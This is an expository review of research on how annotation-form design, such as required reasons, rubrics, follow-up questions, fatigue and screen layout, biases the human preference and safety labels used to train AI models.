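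The timing of the reason may also matter. In the jam and poster studies, people wrote their reasons before giving their ratings, so the reasons could affect the ratings. Moving the text box to the next page, as in one version of the Lohnspiegel survey, prevents this for a single question if people can't go back. But an annotator who judges hundreds of pairs knows from the second pair onwards that they will have to give a reason, and may start looking for one while reading. None of these experiments varied the type of task, the form of the reason and the timing separately, so they can't show which matters most.

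Preference labelling includes both kinds of judgment. Checking which of two answers gives the correct tax deadline is like judging a web page, and annotators will probably do it better if they have to quote the relevant sentence. Choosing between Lambert's two poems about an optimistic goldfish is more like rating jam.

Requiring a reason can reduce carelessness but add bias. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but 30% of all annotators click at random when no reason is needed. A then gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% of the labels. Now suppose that requiring a reason stops all the random clicking, but makes a fifth of those who prefer A choose B instead, because B is easier to defend. A's share falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, and B wins. A bias towards one answer can reverse the result in this way, while random clicking only moves it towards a tie.

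Agreement between annotators can rise even when having to give a reason pushes them toward the answer that is easier to defend. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B. Two of them picked at random agree 52% of the time. If B is easier to defend and enough of them switch that 80% choose it, agreement rises to 68%. In the web-page experiment, the researchers could treat higher agreement as a good sign because they could also check the ratings against TREC's. Developers who ask people which poem they prefer have no reference ratings to check against.

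### Scoring against stated criteria

A developer can give annotators a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, instead of asking for their own reasons. The annotator then judges the answer one criterion at a time. Wilson and Schooler similarly had students evaluate every attribute of every course.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with choosing between two answers. They recruited 51 practising lawyers and used 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for jurors. For each task, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer. The lawyers alternated between methods, scoring the three answers to one task with a rubric written by legal experts and comparing the answers to the next task in pairs.

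| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Favoured the answer meant to be better | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |

The difference in rank correlation looks much larger than the difference in the row above because it comes from pooled judgments, with about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels in each task. If each lawyer has a 67% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 17 lawyers will usually choose it, and the three levels will end up in the right order. If each has a 54% chance, the majority will often be wrong.

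When Yang and colleagues compared rubric scores for answers at different quality levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. This fits Wilson and Schooler's idea that evaluating many attributes makes options seem more alike. But *JudgmentBench* doesn't isolate that effect, because the lawyers who used a rubric also scored each answer on its own instead of comparing it with another. The rubrics may also have measured different qualities from the ones the researchers varied, which included nuance and willingness to take a position.

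The better answers were usually longer, so the lawyers could have favoured them partly for their length. Some of the lawyers returned for 300 further comparisons, using new versions of the lower-quality answers that reversed which answer was longer. The lawyers had chosen the better answers more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the researchers estimated that about 66% of that excess was associated with length.

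If that proportion held for all the comparisons, only about 6 of the 17 percentage points above chance would be unrelated to length. Lawyers would then have favoured the better answer about 56% of the time, little more than the 54% for rubrics, although rubric scores may also depend partly on length. Length is not necessarily a bias here, since covering more exceptions may make a legal analysis both better and longer.

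Comparisons were still more than twice as fast, though relying on length as a shortcut may have contributed. But rubrics record which criteria an answer met, so a developer can see why it scored badly. The lawyers used criteria that other experts had written, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if they explained their choices in their own words.

### Whether the written reason is the real one

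A developer may collect annotators' reasons to learn what people value in an answer. Using the reasons this way assumes that the reason an annotator writes is the one that led to the choice.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) tested a similar assumption at a supermarket. They invited shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and choose the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly swapped the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

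Many shoppers were therefore explaining why they preferred a product they had turned down. An annotator would be much more likely to notice if two written answers changed places, since the text stays on the screen. But the experiment shows that people can give a reason for a choice that isn't what caused it.

People sometimes describe their own judgments accurately. In a study that Newell and Shanks discuss, researchers asked 19 flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, the rules they stated predicted their judgments better than weights calculated from their past decisions. Newell and Shanks argue that some apparent failures of self-knowledge come from poor measurement. For example, a doctor who uses either weight or blood pressure to judge the same risk may truthfully call both important, but a statistical analysis would find that each had only a moderate effect.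 Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that measurement quality limits this research, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

The design of the form also affects which reasons people give. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, had 332 people label ten film reviews as positive or negative and then, on the next screen, mark the words that supported the label. Some could drag the cursor across a whole phrase, while others had to click each word.

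The typical participant marked 14.2% of the words when dragging was possible and 5.7% when it wasn't. The figure fell to 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". In one review, half the participants who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen". Only one in 18 of those asked to click on words did so, although all of them marked "worst". Adjectives made up 17% of the words marked by participants who could drag and 37% of those marked by participants asked to click on words. A developer who took the marked words as the causes of the judgments would conclude that the participants asked to click on words cared more about adjectives, when the main difference was that they had a less convenient way to mark phrases.

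Participants almost always agreed about whether a review was positive or negative, but their agreement about which words supported the label was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to mark words that supported the opposite label as well. In two of the three groups given this task, more than 70% of participants marked at least one word, such as "interesting" in "not very interesting", for both labels. The marks can therefore mislead a model that processes words without their context.

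Marking reasons in film reviews took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, whereas the experienced workers who judged web pages took almost no extra time to give reasons. Film reviews are easy to label, so finding the evidence adds work, but judging a web page may already involve finding the relevant passage. Sullivan and colleagues point out that a developer could instead collect 2.5 times as many labels without reasons in the same time.

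Some annotators may use a chatbot to write their reasons. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in a small study used a language model to help them summarise texts. The share of annotators who use one to explain their preferences today may be different, because the task is different and chatbots have improved a great deal since then. But both tasks require workers to write short passages that a chatbot can produce in seconds.

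Chatbots weaken one of the main arguments for requiring reasons, which is that inventing a plausible reason takes at least as much effort as judging honestly. McDonnell and colleagues expected this to be true, and in 2016 it probably was. An annotator can now pick an answer at random, paste both answers into a chatbot and ask it to defend the choice, with a supporting quotation if the form requires one. The reason may then pass review even though the annotator has read neither answer.

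## When one answer takes more work than another

Some forms ask for an explanation only after certain answers. If marking a chatbot's response as harmful opens a text box, but marking it as safe leads straight to the next item, an annotator can save time by calling a borderline response safe, a form of motivated misreporting.

### Follow-up questions in surveys

Many surveys use filter questions to decide which follow-up questions to ask. An interviewer might ask whether someone has ever held a part-time job and, after a "yes", ask when, for how many hours a week and in which industry. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come right after each "yes", while in the grouped format they come after all the filter questions. Only the interleafed format lets people learn that saying "no" shortens the interview while they still have filter questions to answer.

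In early experiments with mental health questions, people gave fewer "yes" answers to the later filters in the interleafed format, where follow-up questions come right after each filter, than in the grouped format. But they may have been avoiding the sensitive subject rather than the extra questions. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) therefore used mostly harmless topics. People still generally gave fewer "yes" answers in the interleafed format, and the gap grew as they went through more filters. It was also larger when the follow-up questions were harder, as one would expect if people were avoiding work.

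The format that produces fewer "yes" answers could still be the more accurate one, because the grouped format might collect false "yes" answers from people who agree with whatever they are asked. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested both explanations in a German telephone survey by comparing people's answers with administrative records. The survey had 18 filter questions about clothing purchases, jobs and income, each with four follow-ups, so someone who said "yes" to everything faced 72 follow-up questions.

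Answers in the grouped format were more accurate. The records gave strong evidence of motivated misreporting and weaker evidence that people were just agreeing. But Eckman and colleagues found that the misreporting didn't always occur. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020), which reanalysed 1,200 of the interviews, reports that only 19% of the people selected for the survey took part.

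The grouped format has drawbacks too. Kreuter and colleagues, who could check some of the answers, found no evidence that grouping made the filter answers more accurate. Grouping also left more of the follow-up questions unanswered. People who can't avoid follow-ups by saying "no" can still refuse to answer them, so hiding the extra work may partly move the shortcuts to later in the survey.

Eckman and Kreuter (2018), in *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, found a similar trade-off when they asked people about every employer they had worked for. Some people first gave the number of employers, while others described one employer at a time and could stop after each. One format produced more accurate counts, and the other produced better answers to the follow-up questions.

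Researchers mostly haven't found more misreporting among people who find surveys a greater burden, though they expected to. In *Motivated misreporting in smartphone surveys*, Daikeler, Bach and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 3,517 members of a German online panel to a computer or a smartphone. People on both devices gave fewer "yes" answers in the interleafed format, and the number of "yes" answers didn't differ by device. Bach and colleagues found only limited evidence that people who were reluctant to take part misreported more.

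Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, found the effect even in a Dutch panel where each "yes" led to only two more questions. It was no worse when the panel answered the same questions a month later, so people may learn the shortcut afresh each time instead of remembering it. That would matter when comparing chatbot users, who might give feedback once a month, with paid annotators, who may judge hundreds of answers in a row.

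*Using Digital Technologies in Clinical HIV Research* describes a phone diary about the sex lives of adolescent males. Participants who reported no partners answered 38 questions, while those who reported five could be asked up to 748. Participants tended to report fewer partners than they had.

### When only one answer needs an example

*Asking follow-up probes for selected responses in survey scales can affect responses* (Wright, 2026) reports the survey experiment closest to a feedback form with a compulsory comment. Wright gave 1,048 people on Prolific a standard mental health questionnaire. Each of its 12 questions had two possible answers, one of which suggested a problem, such as being less able to concentrate than usual. Half the participants only answered the questions. The other half also had to describe an example in at least 50 characters each time they chose the answer that suggested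 a problem.

| | No example required | Example required after a "problem" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a problem, first question | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| Reported a problem, second question | 45.1% | 38.1% |
| Reported a problem, last question | 42.7% | 23.4% |
| Average number of problems reported, out of 12 | 5.17 | 3.26 |
| Average time for the whole survey | 3.0 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The groups answered the first question almost identically, before anyone had written an example. By the second question they differed by seven percentage points, and by the last, people who had to give examples were little more than half as likely to report a problem as those who didn't. Everyone got the questions in the same order, so the gap could have grown partly because the later questions were easier to deny.

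Participants took about five seconds to answer a question, but the extra time in the second group averaged nearly 80 seconds per example. Everyone received $2, so reporting problems lowered a participant's hourly pay.

Dropout explains little of the difference between the groups, which had 536 and 512 people. Even if the second group was smaller because 24 more people quit, and each of them would have reported 12 problems, including them would have raised its average to only 3.65.

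Wright offers explanations besides saving time. Describing one bad experience may make it harder to remember a different one. It may also change what people count as a problem. After writing about a sleepless week, someone might decide a single bad night isn't worth reporting. The experiment had no medical records or interviews to check answers against, so it can't show how many were false.

### Checking figures extracted by AI

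Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested motivated misreporting in a labelling task with known correct answers. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure above it for a particular year and type of emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

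They varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The other half only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants who had to type the correct value marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more of the real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall they were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). In a regression that adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and time spent on the task, they still marked fewer figures as wrong and raised fewer false alarms, but their accuracy was no different.

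Accuracy can hold steady or rise in this way because it combines both kinds of mistake. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, a rise of three percentage points in missed errors cancels out a four-point fall in false alarms. For accuracy to rise by two points despite the same rise in missed errors, false alarms would have to fall by nearly nine points.

People may have raised fewer false alarms because they wanted to avoid typing, which would make them less willing to mark any figure as wrong, whether or not it was. But the typing could also have made them more careful. Someone who suspects an error and looks for the correct value may discover that the AI's figure was right. Similarly, workers judged a web page's relevance better when they had to copy a sentence from it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed another group who had to type a value whichever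 answer they gave.

Beck and colleagues write in their abstract that requiring corrections reduced people's engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. They don't mention in the abstract that false alarms also fell or that accuracy did not fall. In the body of the paper, they more cautiously describe a "weak tendency" to report fewer errors to save work.

The bonus for accuracy slightly increased the number of figures marked as wrong, but the effect was too small to matter, and accuracy didn't improve. Perhaps the bonus was too small, people didn't expect to reach the top 10%, or they were already doing their best at a difficult task. They caught 82% of errors in which a digit was wrong, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. This suggests that they left some errors unreported because they hadn't noticed them, rather than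 because reporting them took effort.

The order of the errors made no clear difference either. Participants who were more favourable towards AI missed more errors, but the researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants and couldn't assign attitudes at random.

Ten tables take only about ten minutes. Beck and colleagues note that typing corrections could become more of a burden over a longer task, and that people might then become more likely to miss errors.

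### How accuracy can hide the bias

In the emissions experiment, the researchers decided how many figures were wrong. In practice, the share of answers that deserve a flag affects whether requiring a reason raises or lowers accuracy. Suppose annotators check 1,000 chatbot answers, 200 of them harmful. If they can flag an answer without giving a reason, they miss 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. If they must write a reason for each flag, they miss 25% and wrongly flag 2%.

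| | No reason required | Reason required for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 180 | 150 |
| Harmful answers missed | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Share of all answers flagged | 22.0% | 16.6% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 90% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, even though annotators now miss two and a half times as many harmful answers. A manager who reviewed only the flagged answers would think the work had improved, since nine in ten flags are now correct, up from eight in ten.

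With the same error rates but only 50 harmful answers in 1,000, requiring a reason would raise accuracy from about 95% to 97%, but raters would still miss two and a half times as many harmful answers. At these error rates, requiring a reason improves accuracy whenever fewer than one answer in six is harmful.

The share of answers flagged is also misleading if the form changes. Suppose a developer tests one model with the simple flag and its successor with the flag that needs a reason. The successor would appear to produce harmful answers about a quarter less often, even if the two models were identical. Wright warns against this kind of comparison in surveys, and adds that people's strategies may change as a survey goes on. If annotators flag less as they learn how much typing a flag requires, a model tested late in their shift would look safer than one tested early.

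Missed flags also do more damage than missing labels. A user who doesn't respond leaves the developer with no judgment to train on, but an annotator who avoids flagging a harmful answer wrongly labels it safe. In the example, 6% of the answers labelled safe are harmful when a flag requires a reason, compared with under 3% when it doesn't. A model trained on those labels would learn to treat the harmful answers as acceptable.

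### Comments on preference forms

Neither experiment involved comparing chatbot answers, so the size of these effects in preference data is unknown. But preference forms can create the same incentive whenever one option requires a comment and another doesn't.

When a rating scale requires a comment with the lowest score, people can avoid writing one by choosing the next score up. Suppose 100 annotators rate an answer from 1 to 5, and 20 would give it a 1 while 80 would give it a 4, for an average of 3.4. If half of those 20 choose 2 to avoid the comment, the average rises only to 3.5, but the number of 1s halves. A developer who uses the lowest ratings to find serious failures would miss many of them.

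If annotators must write a comment when they rate one answer "much better" than another, they may choose "slightly better" instead. They still pick the same winner, so this doesn't affect a reward model trained only on which answer won. But a model trained on the strength of each preference would learn to score the clearest differences as small.

Requiring a comment only for "both bad" could also change the winner. On Arena, where voters don't have to explain themselves, about 17% of votes in one large sample rejected both answers. If a comment had been required and half of those voters had picked a winner to avoid writing one, the share would have fallen to about 8.5%. The other 8.5% would have been recorded as preferences for answers the voters thought were bad. Voters who don't care which bad answer wins may well pick the longer one or the first one they read.

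Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman (2015), in *Motivated misreporting*, conclude that interviewers seem to contribute to misreporting in surveys, since they, like respondents, can save themselves work by recording a "no". A support worker who records customers' feedback about a chatbot could have the same motive if a complaint requires a longer form than a compliment.

### Ties, "don't know" and skipping

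Often the option that takes the least work lets annotators withhold their opinion rather than give a false one. For example, if they must explain any preference but not a tie, they can choose "tie" and move on.

The effect on the data depends partly on how the developer treats ties. Suppose that of 1,000 annotators, 360 prefer answer A, 240 prefer answer B and 400 have no preference. If everyone answers honestly, A gets 60% of the votes that name a winner. If a third of those who prefer each answer press "tie" to avoid writing a reason, A still has 60% of the remaining votes, 240 to 160. A developer who discards ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would lose data but not introduce a bias. A developer who counts a tie as half a vote for each answer would see A's share fall from 56% to 54%, so the answers would look closer than they are.

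But the two sides may not be equally willing to write. If half of A's supporters press "tie" and only a fifth of B's do, B wins by 192 votes to 180.

Annotators don't seem to overuse "don't know" when the other options are easy. In their 2024 comparison of labelling and surveys, Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) that offered half the labellers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. On Lohnspiegel, by contrast, far more visitors chose to proceed without answering when a comment box appeared beside the question. The two groups had different reasons for taking part, but the comparison suggests that people avoid answering more often when doing so saves them more work.

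People can also use these options to give useful information. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which labellers marking the relationships between things named in a text could flag a label as uncertain. They used the flag more in some genres than in others, and the model trained on their labels performed poorly in the same genres. A developer who saw only the labels wouldn't know that the labellers had found those texts difficult too.

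Skipping an item removes it altogether, and annotators may skip to protect themselves as well as to save time. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours observing work at two annotation centres in India in the summer of 2022. Team leaders tracked how many tasks each person completed per hour and told annotators they could go to lunch only after meeting the hourly target. When a reviewer changed a label, the original annotator got an error on their record. Speed and accuracy both counted towards a performance score.

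In one project, annotators had to decide whether two listings were for the same product. One annotator, whom the researchers call Teju, couldn't tell whether an item was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the listing, but none of them was sure either. One advised her to "just skip the task", because if the team's accuracy dropped, they would all have to attend a meeting and listen to a lecture.

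The group wasn't being lazy, since it had already spent more time on the item than its hourly targets encouraged. A guess could also have counted against Teju, whereas skipping couldn't. The study is qualitative, so it shows why annotators skip difficult items but not how often. Product matching also differs from preference judgments because there is a correct answer, even if the annotators can't find it, while a preference usually doesn't have one. But if a manager compares annotators' choices with the majority's, a guess on a close pair can count against them too.

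Skipping hard items can also make annotators look more accurate. Suppose they are right about 98% of 800 easy items and 70% of 200 hard ones, which is 92.4% overall. If they skip half the hard ones, their accuracy rises to 94.9%, even though their judgment hasn't improved. Hard items now make up 11% of the data instead of 20%, so the model is trained on fewer of the cases that people find difficult.

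### Whether to force a choice

A developer can remove these options and make annotators choose, as Anthropic did with an early scale that had no midpoint. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to force a choice. Supporters say that a "don't know" option lets people avoid thinking about a question they could answer. Critics say that having no opinion is a legitimate answer, and that people forced to give an opinion will make one up.

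Another argument for forcing a choice when collecting preference data is that someone who says two answers are equal may still lean slightly towards one. A tie button would hide these slight leanings, and a thousand of them together can show which answer is better.

People without a preference may not choose at random. In the earlier example, A's share would be 56% if the 400 undecided annotators split evenly. But if 70% of them chose B because it was longer or appeared first, A's share would fall to 48% and B would win. Removing the tie button can therefore reverse the result, as can keeping it if people use it to avoid writing. With the button, the developer can at least see an unusual number of ties, but without it they can't tell a forced guess from a real preference.

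Which risk is greater depends on the rest of the form. If all the options take about the same work, the "don't know" experiment gives some reason to expect that few annotators will opt out just to avoid judging, and those who do opt out may have found the pair hard to judge. If only a preference requires a written reason, a tie could mean that the answers are equally good or that the annotator didn't want to type.

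## Long tasks, tired annotators and screen layout

People's judgments can get worse as a task goes on, even when every option on a form takes the same amount of work. An annotator may read the first pair of answers closely but skim the hundredth.

### What length does in surveys

For *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (2009), Galesic and Bosnjak told people in Croatia that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Fewer people started when the stated time was longer, according to figures in *Surely Shorter is Better?* by Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025). Galesic's earlier paper, *Dropouts on the Web*, reports how many people quit a Croatian survey of the unemployed that used the same three stated lengths.

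| Stated length | Started | Quit before the end, among those who started | Would finish, out of 100 people, if both rates applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% | 32% | 51 |
| 20 minutes | 65% | 43% | 37 |
| 30 minutes | 62% | 53% | 29 |

More people quit the longer surveys, partly because they had more time in which to quit. About 30% of people had left after roughly ten minutes, regardless of how long they had been told the survey would be.

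On the page just before they quit, people answered 89% of the questions, compared with 94% on other pages, and their written answers were about half as long. An annotator who abandons a batch may likewise have been giving careless labels for a while, and those labels stay in the data.

The people who quit didn't have noticeably different opinions, though. Galesic compared their answers to 173 questions with those of people who finished. In the two shorter versions, about 5% of the questions showed a statistically significant difference, as chance alone would produce. In the longest version 8.4% did, but the excess disappeared when Galesic adjusted for characteristics such as age and education.

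People who stay to the end also put less effort into later questions. Galesic and Bosnjak found that answers to these questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note that people in the same study also left more questions blank near the end.

Later questions may be harder or duller than earlier ones, so the clearest evidence of fatigue comes from randomizing their order. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* reports such an experiment with in-person surveys lasting two to three hours. An extra hour of survey before a question made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip it. It also lowered reported spending on food by 25%, because people skipped more of the items that made up the total. Fatigue therefore biased the total downward as well as making it noisier.

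Shortening a survey doesn't always help much. In Austria, Hanson and colleagues compared a 50-minute questionnaire with a 35-minute one. Slightly more people responded to the shorter version, but it didn't clearly improve the mix of respondents or the quality of their answers. Both versions were long, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of cutting a form from five minutes to one.

### How labels change during a task

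Labels can also change as a task goes on. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a 2024 study, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, which found that the more tweets people had already labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small. Tiredness is one possible cause, but people may also get used to offensive language, or start to reserve the label for worse cases.

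Even a small drift in annotators' ratings can make a model tested late in a shift look safer than one tested early. Mixing the two models' answers in random order throughout the shift would spread the drift evenly between them.

Two newer studies tracked the same annotators over several batches. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 to 1.5 labels at first to 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. This means the chance that a label repeated the one before it rose from about 30% to between 41% and 47%.

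The study treats long runs of the same label as a sign that annotators have stopped paying attention. Runs of five or more became more common mainly for two of the three annotators, in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. Runs would also get longer if the later batches contained more texts with the same sentiment, so they are a reason to check the labels but don't prove carelessness.

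Drift can also happen between sessions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two annotators label examples in random order, with the option of marking them as annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was steady after the first fifth of the task. The other annotator's rate for examples from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so growing tiredness during a session doesn't explain the jump.

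The score an annotator gives an item can also depend on the item before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found such effects in three datasets (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*). After a very poor answer, for example, an annotator may score a mediocre one higher by contrast, or may stay in a critical mood and score it lower.

### One screen or two

Screen layout can change labels even in a short task. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and each tweet was labelled by three people in each layout.

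They then trained language models on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. Each accuracy figure below is the mean of a model's accuracy on tweets that had the label and its accuracy on tweets that didn't.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
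| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

People applied each label least often when the questions shared a screen. This fits satisficing, since they could tick one box and move on without much thought about the other, whereas separate screens made them consider each label in turn. But there were no correct answers to check against, so people may have missed real cases on the single screen, or they may have seen hate speech that wasn't there on the separate screens.

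When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied a label less often if it came second. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made the second round of labels worse. Judging the same tweets by a different standard first could also have changed how annotators saw them.

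Models trained on the single-screen labels were the least accurate at detecting offensive language, by two to three percentage points, but their accuracy on hate speech was in the middle. Models did no better when tested on labels from the layout they had been trained on, so a mismatch between training and test labels doesn't explain the differences.

Separate screens can also produce fewer labels. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues describe, people called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions shared a screen and 34% to 35% when they were on separate screens. A developer therefore can't correct for a layout by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

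AI labels also vary with the design of the task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models in 12 versions of the task. The share of tweets given each label varied across versions with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 across the five layouts used with human annotators. Showing a model six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share it labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 points.

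The two sets of designs varied different things, so this doesn't prove that models are generally more sensitive than people. But language models don't get tired or bored, and their labels still changed with the design, so a layout effect in human labels is not enough to show that people were saving effort.

### Shortcuts in comparing long answers

Comparing two chatbot answers takes much more reading than labelling a tweet. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) break the work into steps. The annotator reads the conversation and both answers, finds the parts that correspond, compares them, and combines those comparisons into one choice. If one answer mentions a side effect in its second paragraph and the other in its sixth, the annotator has to remember the first mention or scroll back to it.

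An annotator who wants to save effort can judge by something easier to see:

- Length: the longer answer looks more thorough.
- Formatting: headings and bullet points make an answer look well organised.
- Position: the answer on the left, or the one read first, becomes the default choice.
- First impression: a good opening settles the matter, and the annotator skims the rest.

These shortcuts often give the right result. But they take almost no effort, so they can still influence annotators who are paying less attention to the content.

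An extra term in the Bradley-Terry formula shows what this could do. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B, but B is longer, and its length is worth 0.6 points to annotators at a glance. Let a be the attention they pay to the content, from 0 to 1:

log-odds of choosing A = a × 1 − 0.6

With full attention, the log-odds are 0.4 and A wins 60% of the time. Halving the attention lowers the log-odds to −0.1 and A's share to 47.5%, so B becomes the favourite even though its length matters no more than before. Random clicking would only move A's share towards 50%.

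There is little direct evidence on whether effort changes how much people use these shortcuts when judging chatbot answers. *JudgmentBench* links lawyers' quick comparisons with length, but the researchers didn't vary how much time the lawyers had.

Shi and colleagues tried to make the reading easier with an interface that splits each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers. In a study with 160 people, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7%, and by 6.4% among people who were unsure. People also took an average of 18 seconds longer per choice, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

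Accuracy here means agreement with labels in a dataset that Anthropic collected. The people who made those labels compared ordinary blocks of text and may have used shortcuts themselves. If the new interface helped someone notice a mistake that the original annotator missed, that better judgment would count as wrong. The researchers also say the interface suits factual comparisons better than judgments of tone, style or coherence.

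### What annotators read before choosing

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read the answers they were comparing. Three hundred people each judged ten pairs from the same Anthropic dataset. The text was blurred until a person moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could log which words each person uncovered and for how long. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three people.

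People often decided before reaching the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. An annotator may have good reason to stop reading an answer that is already clearly worse, but a serious mistake in the last paragraph is then less likely to affect the choice.

For example, suppose everyone who reads answer B to the end notices a dangerous error and picks A, while 80% of those who stop early pick B for its better opening. If 40% stop early, B gets 32% of the labels. If tiredness raises the share who stop early to 70%, B gets 56%. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to favour a strong opening over a safe ending.

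De Langis and colleagues found no preference for the left or right answer. They randomised which side each answer appeared on, so a preference for one side would have added noise without consistently favouring either answer. Each person judged only ten pairs, so the study can't show whether such a preference develops over a long shift.

In 54% of cases, people reread a section, most often the answer they went on to choose. Rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other about a pair. People who disagreed were more likely to switch back and forth between the two answers, which happened in about 18% of cases. They also read more slowly, by about 23 milliseconds a word, or roughly six seconds for two answers of average length.

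These are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned annotators to reread. Annotators may both switch between answers more and disagree more when the answers are similar in quality. Careful annotators may also be more likely both to reread and to agree with one another. So making everyone reread might not raise agreement, and stopping annotators from switching between answers could make their judgments worse.

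The blurred text probably also changed how people read. In a pilot study, some participants said using the mouse slowed them down, while others felt it helped them concentrate. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants matched the dataset's original label only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, which is another reason to be cautious about using those labels to measure accuracy.

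### Answers without an opinion

Some annotators may read everything and still have no real preference. Survey researchers call an answer from someone without an opinion a non-attitude. People may give one because they want to be helpful or don't want to look ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

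Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to preference data. They argue that a genuine preference should survive changes that don't matter, and they propose four tests:

- Temporal consistency: the person gives the same judgment when the same item comes up again later.
- Framing consistency: the judgment stays the same when only the wording changes.
- Order consistency: the person picks the same answer when the two answers swap places.
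- Cross-item consistency: the person takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

An annotator can pass all four tests without measuring what the developer wants. For example, if the developer uses "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" but the annotator always takes it to mean "informative", the labels will be consistent but will measure the wrong quality.

The researchers ran the temporal test on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and the framing test on PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. They first looked for pairs of very similar items that one person had rated at least 15 points apart. These made up 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

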